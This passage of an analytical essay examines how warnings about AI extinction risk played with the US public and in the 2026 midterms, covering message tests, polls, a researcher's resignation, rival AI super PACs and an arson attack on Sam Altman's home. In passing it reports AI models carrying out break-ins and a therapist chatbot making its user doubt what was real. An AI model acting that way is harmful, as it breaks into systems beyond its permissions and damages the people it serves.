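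So the distraction hypothesis looks wrong about individuals who read a few headlines. But Hickok's complaint is mostly about policymakers and money. The experiments did not include senators, who can hold only a limited number of hearings, or foundations, which have limited budgets.

Engagious found that the evidence behind a warning matters as much as its subject. The firm ran dial tests, in which listeners turn a dial to show whether they like what they hear, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In July they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August participants heard the Hugging Face story instead, and people who had dismissed the danger as speculation now took it seriously.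 Several described *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* as coming true.

Focus groups are small, and the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an open admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The result still fits the commonsense idea that an event persuades people who don't trust the person telling them about it. The July groups also supported all six policies the firm proposed, including federal testing, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for these measures therefore don't need to convince anybody that AI will kill them, but MIRI does, because it wants a worldwide halt, which was not among the six policies.

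### Wanting to act

The message test in *From catastrophic to concrete* came closest to measuring what would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety, and two partners showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages that they could all rate as important on an ordinary scale.

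Messages about jobs did best, while those about children did well more consistently. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The three organisations had already argued for emphasising nearer harms before the test, so they had an interest in the result. But they also think extinction is a real danger, and they could do little to bias the answers except through the wording of the messages. Wording did affect the scores, since mental health did badly largely because of one message, about a therapist chatbot that made its user doubt what was real. With only three messages per theme, a better one about extinction might have moved that theme up a place or two.

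The ranking is also relative, so a message that came last of six may still persuade people. Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to a representative. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely thought of it as a political problem, and they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore mobilise fewer people than its score suggests.

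Search data give a rough idea of what people do without prompting, though searching takes only seconds. The 2023 extinction statement and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter got worldwide coverage, but few people searched for "AI extinction" afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that families linked to chatbots.

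Warnings about AI also compete with the public's other concerns. When Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59 per cent of people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The most common objection, given by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more. These people may think extinction is possible and still want the government to deal with something else first.

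### Coxon's resignation

All of these tests took place before the warning reached its largest audience, through Jacob Coxon's posts of 8 September. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He warned that AI could kill everyone and accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. He also said that many executives and senior researchers tried to sound sensible in the press but admitted their fear in private.

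Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his posts at length, and they were less hopeless than their most famous sentence. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but thought they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. He believed that American companies could agree to slow down, since incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made such an agreement more realistic. He thought a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

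Hubinger's reply had 37 million views by 10 September. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he feared future systems that improve themselves, but this got much less attention. When Geoffrey Hinton defended Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." Coxon appeared on PBS and told Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years.

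Politicians responded quickly. On 15 September Bernie Sanders, who had just introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, and Steve Bannon headlined the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Sanders accused Congress of neglecting the subject under both parties, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of a slowdown, and Altman and Musk also said it was time to pace development. Trump rejected a ban because he wanted America to lead, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

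By 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

### The polls before and after

In a natural experiment, researchers compare people an event reached with people it missed. So much of the country followed the story of Coxon's resignation that there was almost no comparison group. Researchers can instead compare opinion before and after, but only if a pollster asked the same question both times.

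Reuters/Ipsos polls found that 36 per cent of Americans thought AI had a negative effect on society in August and 39 per cent in the four days to 20 September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Only 11 per cent thought the effect was positive. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points, so the rise may not be real.

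A similar question showed no rise over a longer period. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 53 per cent of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, although the break-ins and Coxon's resignation happened between the two polls. However, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 38 per cent were very concerned. Most people can evidently worry about human survival without changing their minds about how AI affects their daily lives.

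Concern about AI has changed most clearly along political lines. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. The polls are three years apart, so the change cannot be attributed to a single event, but the lack of growth among conservatives is discouraging for campaigners who hope for a bipartisan movement. It is also consistent with what Engagious heard in July, when warnings from company chiefs moved liberals but not conservatives.

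| Pollster and question | Before | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | about the same (March 2026) | 53% |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

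Many people compared poll figures that measure different things. The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and headlines reported that 63 per cent thought AI could destroy humanity. That figure includes everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk, so comparing it with the 53 per cent who called this outcome likely in October 2025 does not show a ten-point rise in a year. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks the 63 per cent down into 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. People who see a moderate risk do not necessarily think the outcome is likely, and without them the figure is 37 per cent.

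The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 61 per cent of the right and 72 per cent of the left saw at least a moderate risk. In a YouGov poll a few days later, 29 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats said the risks of AI were very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

Even a real rise in September would have several possible causes. On 18 September, while Reuters/Ipsos was still collecting answers, Google confirmed break-ins by its own models. Data centres were angering their neighbours in an election season. An Associated Press poll found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, and Coxon's warning was not about the environment. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that people were also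 worried about their jobs, though optimistic about what AI could do for science. Some of the rise may come from the companies, since people who hear Amodei and Altman ask for a slowdown have a new reason to want one.

The public did not come round to MIRI's remedy either. CBS found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Even after two weeks of television about machines that might kill everyone, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

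### Did journalists defer to insiders?

Critics of the coverage thought journalists had believed Coxon because of where he worked. Ball found it odd that a junior researcher had set off a political scramble by making claims that Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had made for years. He was dismayed at how little anyone examined where the claims came from. Emily Bender's complaint that the news treats insiders as the experts applies to the industry's optimists as well as its pessimists.

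Gary Marcus, who had argued with Alexander over GPT-3, drew a more useful distinction between what Coxon knew and what he was guessing. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted him as a witness to what his colleagues believed, since Coxon had worked at both companies and Hubinger had confirmed his account. But Marcus saw less reason to think that AI researchers know how the rest of the world works. He had never heard anyone from their camp give a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive to kill everyone would do it, and Coxon had not tried. Marcus thought the media rarely made this distinction.

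This criticism of the interviews is fair. Viewers learned that some people at Anthropic are frightened, which is news, but heard very little about why. The Munk debate had the same gap, as Tegmark's critics complained. Journalists could have asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10 per cent. The newsletter Big Technology called such percentages guesswork that only looks mathematical.

Deference does not explain everything, though. Hinton was no longer an employee, and researchers inside the laboratories do see models first. The public is not very deferential either. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Coxon may have convinced people because he had resigned, which looks more sincere than a chief executive's warning. Ball himself offers a simpler explanation, that the posts were the last straw for a public already uneasy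 about AI.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Coxon was not warning about AI to profit from Anthropic's stock, although sceptics suspect that talk of danger attracts investors by making AI look powerful. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their stock, and Coxon left after four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so a rise in the company's value would have earned him nothing. Hubinger still works there, so this defence doesn't apply to him, but announcing that his company has no plan for its most dangerous product would be an odd way to attract investors.

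Big Technology added that the warnings were bad for business. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed fast growth to justify their valuations, and politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and pauses. The newsletter called the warnings "a massive failure" if they were meant as marketing. It saw a possible motive for whistleblowers, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI companies, but thought this did not make their warnings wrong.

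Marcus makes a charge that is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone's motives. He thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, whatever the speakers intended. He writes that each time they announce that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists put in billions more. He offers no figures to show that the warnings caused the investments. Investors also saw rising revenue and better models, and nobody has separated these influences. Public opinion does not settle the question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 11 per cent thought it was good, so the warnings have done little to sell it to the public, but the poll did not survey venture capitalists.

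## Election campaigns and super PACs

Advocates who persuade an official lose much of their work when that official leaves office, as they learned when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Some therefore began spending money to influence who gets elected. They wanted a few members of Congress to make AI safety their main issue, and other politicians to see that supporting it brought help at election time. Others feared that the money would make AI safety look like the cause of one company or one party, and that a public defeat would weaken it. The movement had already lost one expensive election, and its members drew very different lessons from the loss.

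### Carrick Flynn in Oregon, 2022

In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had written about superintelligence with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, ran for the US House of Representatives in a new Oregon district. He campaigned mainly on a promise to prevent pandemics, and eight other Democrats ran against him in the party's primary. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put $10.5 million behind Flynn, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the season up to then, according to *Politics and philosophy*. *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* estimates that individual effective altruists gave perhaps $900,000 more. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 38 per cent of the vote, and Flynn came second with about 19 per cent.

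*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* argues that Flynn was hurt by his link to cryptocurrency but hardly by his link to effective altruism. Rivals and local journalists portrayed him as a "crypto shill", though he seems to have cared little about the subject. He had moved back to Oregon only in 2020 and had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections, partly because he had lived abroad. Bankman-Fried also supported several more experienced politicians that year, and some of them won despite facing the same accusation. The post concluded that effective altruists could win seats if they prepared for years and built local ties first.

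A Democratic organiser from the district replied with a less flattering account. Voters sometimes saw three Flynn advertisements in an hour of television and still could not say what he had done. Fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from the state. The organiser put the cost of Flynn's support at $1,200 a vote. Late in the race, Bankman-Fried's super PAC also ran attack ads that treated a $250 gift from a drug company as if it had financed Salinas's campaign. Before giving, the donors could have learned more from the list of local contributors than from the advertising budget.

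That July, *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* objected to the whole idea. A new member of Congress can do little alone, and only 14 of the 101 representatives who entered the most recent full Congress were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. About 3 per cent of effective altruists are on the right, and nearly all live where only Democrats win, so their candidates would become a faction of the Democratic party. The movement would then lose Republican support, and every rival candidate would have a reason to attack it. The post recommended working with politicians already in office on questions where neither party had a settled position.

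That argument held only while the public and politicians cared little about existential risk and did not link it with either party, as was the case in 2022. By late 2025 the AI industry had its own super PAC, which threatened legislators who wrote AI safety laws, so advocates could no longer expect to be left alone if they stayed out of elections.

### Why some donors tried again

Two of those legislators announced campaigns for Congress within two days of each other in October 2025. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish assessments of catastrophic risks and plans to reduce them. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to AI safety champion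 Scott Wiener*, called the timing an "uncanny, weird coincidence" and recommended giving to both.

Unlike Flynn, Bores and Wiener had won elections before. That mattered to jefftk, who had given to Flynn and concluded from the Oregon race that donors should find out early whether voters like the candidate (*Coming Around To Political Donations*, 2026). By June 2026 jefftk had decided to give mainly through political donations. US law caps what anyone may give directly to a candidate, so the movement's richest supporters can give a candidate no more than an ordinary donor can, even if they put millions into super PACs. Most charitable money cannot go to candidates at all.

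Neyman estimated in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) that a $3,500 donation would bring Bores about five votes and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That comes to $700 a vote, with a roughly 1 in 50,000 chance that any one vote would decide the race. At the same rate, a million dollars would raise his chance by about three percentage points. Neyman thought no other donation then available did as much to make AI go well.

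That judgement depends on how much one member of Congress can do. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks the technology industry's political spending, said a junior member would probably not have an enormous influence on AI law in the next couple of years. She thought the super PACs cared more about the message a win or loss would send to other candidates.

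The donors also ran into the partisan problem that the 2022 post had described. Political gifts are public, and *Considerations around career costs of political donations* advised people who might work in a Republican administration to think before giving to Democrats. Most of jefftk's gifts had gone to Democrats, though jefftk did not choose candidates by party. Thing of Things' *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* advised Americans to give directly to candidates and also made the case against President Trump. A Republican reading it would have had little reason to see AI safety donors as neutral.

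### Two networks with money from the AI industry

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network backs Republicans through the super PAC American Mission and Democrats through Think Big.

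Public First started some months later to oppose it. Its leaders are two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, and Public First also has an arm for each party. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without putting adequate protection in their place. A CNBC article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office found that the two networks differ less than their quarrel suggests. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. Neither wants anything like the worldwide halt that MIRI proposes.

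Anthropic's part in this is easy to overstate. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. However, the nonprofit does not disclose its donors, and a gift for public education can free a group's other money for elections. OpenAI did not fund Leading the Future as a company. Headlines nonetheless described the contest as a war between Anthropic and OpenAI, and so did the politician who won its largest race.

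### Alex Bores in New York

In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to stop Bores from winning the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. It was copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, and other politicians became wary of crossing the industry. The method can work without changing many votes. Neyman pointed out that Bores was already an underdog, so Leading the Future could take credit for his defeat whether or not it had caused it. In April, friends in Washington told Neyman that the threat was working.

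The attack on Bores in Manhattan seems to have helped him. When Leading the Future entered the race, the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10 per cent chance and the favourite, Assemblyman Micah Lasher, 61 per cent. The day before the vote, Bores was at 31 per cent and Lasher at 68, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind. Polls in May had him at most four points behind, and some showed him ahead. Neyman had expected him to say little about AI because voters were not thinking about it. After the attacks, Bores talked about it constantly, and national newspapers wrote about the billionaires trying to stop him.

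Bores lost to Lasher on 23 June, by about 35 per cent to 39. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of Governor Kathy Hochul, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, he wants a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

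Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of spending for him range from $12 million to $19 million because they count different groups. Transformer's total of more than $19 million includes over $13 million from Public First's Democratic arm, $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from one supported by AI workers and effective altruists. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million for Leading the Future and Public First together also implies about $13 million from Public First. After the election, NDTV Profit gave Public First's share as $15 million, which may include costs that the other counts leave out. By any of these estimates, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future. Much of their money arrived late, and he lost by about the margin shown in the least favourable May polls, so the late spending had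 no obvious effect.

According to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Carson called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory" because the safety movement had shown how much money it could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, answered that people only need to spin when they lose. The movement did lose the seat, but Carson's claim about fear has some support. Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, thought the network arguably should have supported Bores, since Lasher might turn out worse for the industry.

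The episode is less encouraging for advocates who worried about branding. The campaign spending became associated with cryptocurrency in Oregon and with Anthropic in New York. One of Transformer's readers wrote that Bores would have more credibility if he weren't taking millions from Anthropic, though strictly speaking he wasn't. The spending also annoyed people who want tougher measures. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Bernie Sanders, complained that the institutional safety coalition was comfortable with "coziness around AI development" and spent heavily against those who would pause it. When a super PAC linked to Anthropic takes sides in Democratic primaries, it is harder for the movement to unite Sanders's supporters with the company's researchers, as it hopes to do.

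### What the advertisements talked about

Very few of the advertisements tried to persuade anyone about AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 to broadcast one for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate (Texas Tribune, 2026). It praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and came closest to AI when it mentioned his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". AP found that the AI and cryptocurrency groups' television spots and leaflets in the Illinois Democratic primaries in March mostly promised to fight Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries. Leading the Future was thus connected to pro-Trump messages in Texas and anti-Trump messages in Illinois.

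Public First's advertising was similar. Its arms are named Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. A report relayed by News Times (2026) described both networks' scripts as so generic that an AI might have written them. Even the attacks on Bores avoided his AI law. They criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

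None of the advertisements in these accounts mentioned extinction, and the super PACs had a practical reason to leave it out. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI came 29th, although no other issue had gained more in importance. A consultant with a million dollars and a month to spend it will choose one of the 28 issues that ranked higher. But a candidate who wins by promising to fight Trump has no mandate on AI, and his voters have learned nothing about it. Advocates who hope that elections will spread the warning have to rely on what the candidates themselves say.

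Some candidates did talk about the dangers of AI. Bores proposed independent safety tests for the most powerful models and perhaps an emergency kill switch. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, whom some Democrats mention as a presidential candidate for 2028, went further. In his victory speech in November, he described technology tycoons who build bunkers while warning that their own creation "risks human extinction". The line came too late to win him votes, but it suggests that an ambitious politician no longer thinks the subject makes him look foolish.

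### How much the networks spent

Published figures for AI-related spending on the midterms range from $79 million to about $117 million. The lower figure comes from Molly White's tracker, which counts super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) puts spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, $170 million of it from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The higher figure adds two amounts reported by NDTV Profit. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

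The difference comes mostly from what is counted. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, so Public First must have spent about $23 million. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, which makes roughly $37 million, some $17 million short of $54 million. It also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and the rest may be overheads, general advertising and gifts to other committees. Public First's total probably includes similar items, such as the $3 million it passed to a committee that supported Wiener.

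Outsiders cannot fully check the super PAC networks' finances. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but in June Politico put its total at more than $75 million. Pledges probably explain much of the gap, and donors can withdraw them.

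### Brockman's withdrawal and the quiet autumn

Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year and planned to give the same again, but backed out after OpenAI's employees protested about the Bores race. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

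*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks largely stayed out of the general election. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. On 26 October, eight days before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. It finished with a little over $20 million.

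Leading the Future says it concentrated on primaries because money does more there to make a candidate known and to shape the candidate's views on AI. That is a sound reason to spend early, but it does not explain why a network that planned to frighten politicians would leave $34 million unspent while voters were choosing which party would control Congress. The people Sledge interviewed thought the networks had discovered how unpopular AI was, and that candidates might not want their help.

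The biggest exception was South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 but where the Republican senator Darline Graham was in unexpected trouble. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million to help her. Accounts that give over $2 million include only American Mission's spending, and NDTV Profit's figure of more than $4.1 million may predate the last reports. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran on protecting children online. Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote.

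### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85 per cent) won. Two races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit counted, so the rate could rise to 90 per cent. Public First supported 17 candidates, of whom 10 (59 per cent) won. Carson celebrated even though the industry's network did much better on these figures.

A super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Suppose that 40 of a network's 48 candidates run in safe seats and all win, but only one of the other eight does. The network has won 41 of 48 races, or 85 per cent, but lost seven of the eight in which its money could have mattered. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Its win rate was 91 per cent overall but only 56 per cent in the competitive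 races.

Win rates also give every race equal weight. Bores was one of Public First's 17 candidates, or 6 per cent of them, but by the network's own figures about 24 per cent of its money went to his race. Leading the Future's largest single expense does not count towards its win rate, because the money was spent to defeat Bores rather than to elect someone.

Leading the Future can fairly reply that the primary usually decides who wins a safe seat. Gober won the Republican nomination with American Mission's help in a district where the Republican nominee usually goes to Congress. The spending may have helped produce such victories. But Kovacevich notes that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. The contested races for which spending is known give a better idea of how much difference the money could make.

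| Contested race | AI-related money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | About $8 million against Bores, at least $12 million for him | Bores lost by about 4 points |
| North Carolina, Democratic primary | $1.6 million from Public First for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham from Leading the Future and its ally | Graham lost |
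| Montana 1st | $590,000 from American Mission for Aaron Flint, over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Over $500,000 from American Mission for Laurie Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | Over $300,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz, in the primaries | Moskowitz won |

Foushee's race is the one that money most likely decided. She led by little more than 1,000 votes on election night, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). At Neyman's price of $700 a vote, $1.6 million would buy about 2,300 votes, more than her lead. That price was a guess about a different district, and super PACs usually pay more than candidates do for television time, so the calculation shows only that the money could have been enough. Foushee now co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Her opponent,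 Nida Allam, was a progressive, and defeating her will not have improved Public First's standing with Shakir and his allies.

Leading the Future backed Flint during the primaries, when Fox News described his district as reliably Republican. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to oppose the industry's groups, then spent more than $1 million against him, and he lost. It also spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a fellow Democrat.

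### The exit polls and the Democratic wave

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That looks very different from 29th place among 39 issues, but the questions also differed. People can truthfully call a dozen things a major factor when asked about each in turn, whereas a ranking makes them put the issues in order. The 56 per cent figure also covers AI and data centres together, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, often because of electricity bills and water. That polling included no question about whether people had voted out of fear of extinction.

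Advocates should be just as careful in interpreting the election results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and races far outside their usual territory, including the governorship of Texas. The wave was already visible in April, before the AI networks had spent most of their money. A Democratic consultant told Fortune (2026) that month that the party had "overperformed everywhere" in that season's elections.

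Candidates' party explains the November results better than the networks' support does. Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. If Public First's safety message had been decisive, its Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law and made it central to his campaign, won a swing district there with Public First's help, but Democrats were winning such districts all over the country without that help. Democrats also won against far larger spending. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race, and the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

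Wiener's victory owes less to the wave, because San Francisco would have sent a Democrat to Congress in any year. It shows that a candidate who wrote a well-known AI safety bill can win there with $3 million in support from Public First, but not that he won because of the bill. It is also unclear whether Bores's AI law affected his loss, since the winner had co-sponsored it. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June the Republican Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate. The same day, Utah Republicans renominated Representative Blake Moore, though his opponent had attacked him for declining to oppose a huge data centre project. Championing AI safety did not ruin these candidates, and the evidence for that is stronger than for Carson's larger claim of a "crushing blow" to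 the industry.

Neither network can be sure that the candidates it helped will support its positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, who was also among the main recipients of its support, wants federal guardrails and says AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids". Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to a bigger obstacle for the safety movement, which is that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto it. Leading the Future therefore needs only a minority of senators on its side, while the safety advocates need Republican votes. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported in close races lost.

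## Whether loud warnings cause violence, partisan attacks or a faster race

Some critics think the warnings do harm whether or not they are true. They blame the advocates for violence against people in the AI industry, for making AI safety a partisan issue, and for speeding up the race that the advocates want to stop. An attack, an insult or a new AI company that follows a warning isn't enough to show that the warning caused it.

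### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, the authorities say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. The fire injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. He had a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document in which he wrote of killing Altman and of humanity's "impending extinction", according to the federal complaint described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

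In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said the defendant had advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). By July the defence was describing acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). An FBI official had called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious" (SFist, *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since someone with psychosis can still plan an attack.

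Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, but he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "close to midnight" and time to do something. A moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence, according to The Decoder (2026). PauseAI banned him after the attack. One moderator began deleting his messages, as the group does with anyone it bans, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might want them.

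Moreno-Gama had also tried the forum of Stop AI, another protest group. Duffy reports for CNN, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned and stopped posting when told it would. Moreno-Gama talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent, but it had removed its co-founders the year before over what it called provocative statements about violence.

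PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. PauseAI also argued that frightened people look for something to do, and that without a peaceful movement they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Moreno-Gama's case doesn't settle this. Two groups told him that violence was off limits, and if the prosecutors are right, he went ahead anyway, but anyone whom such a warning did dissuade would not appear in the news.

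### Who gets the blame

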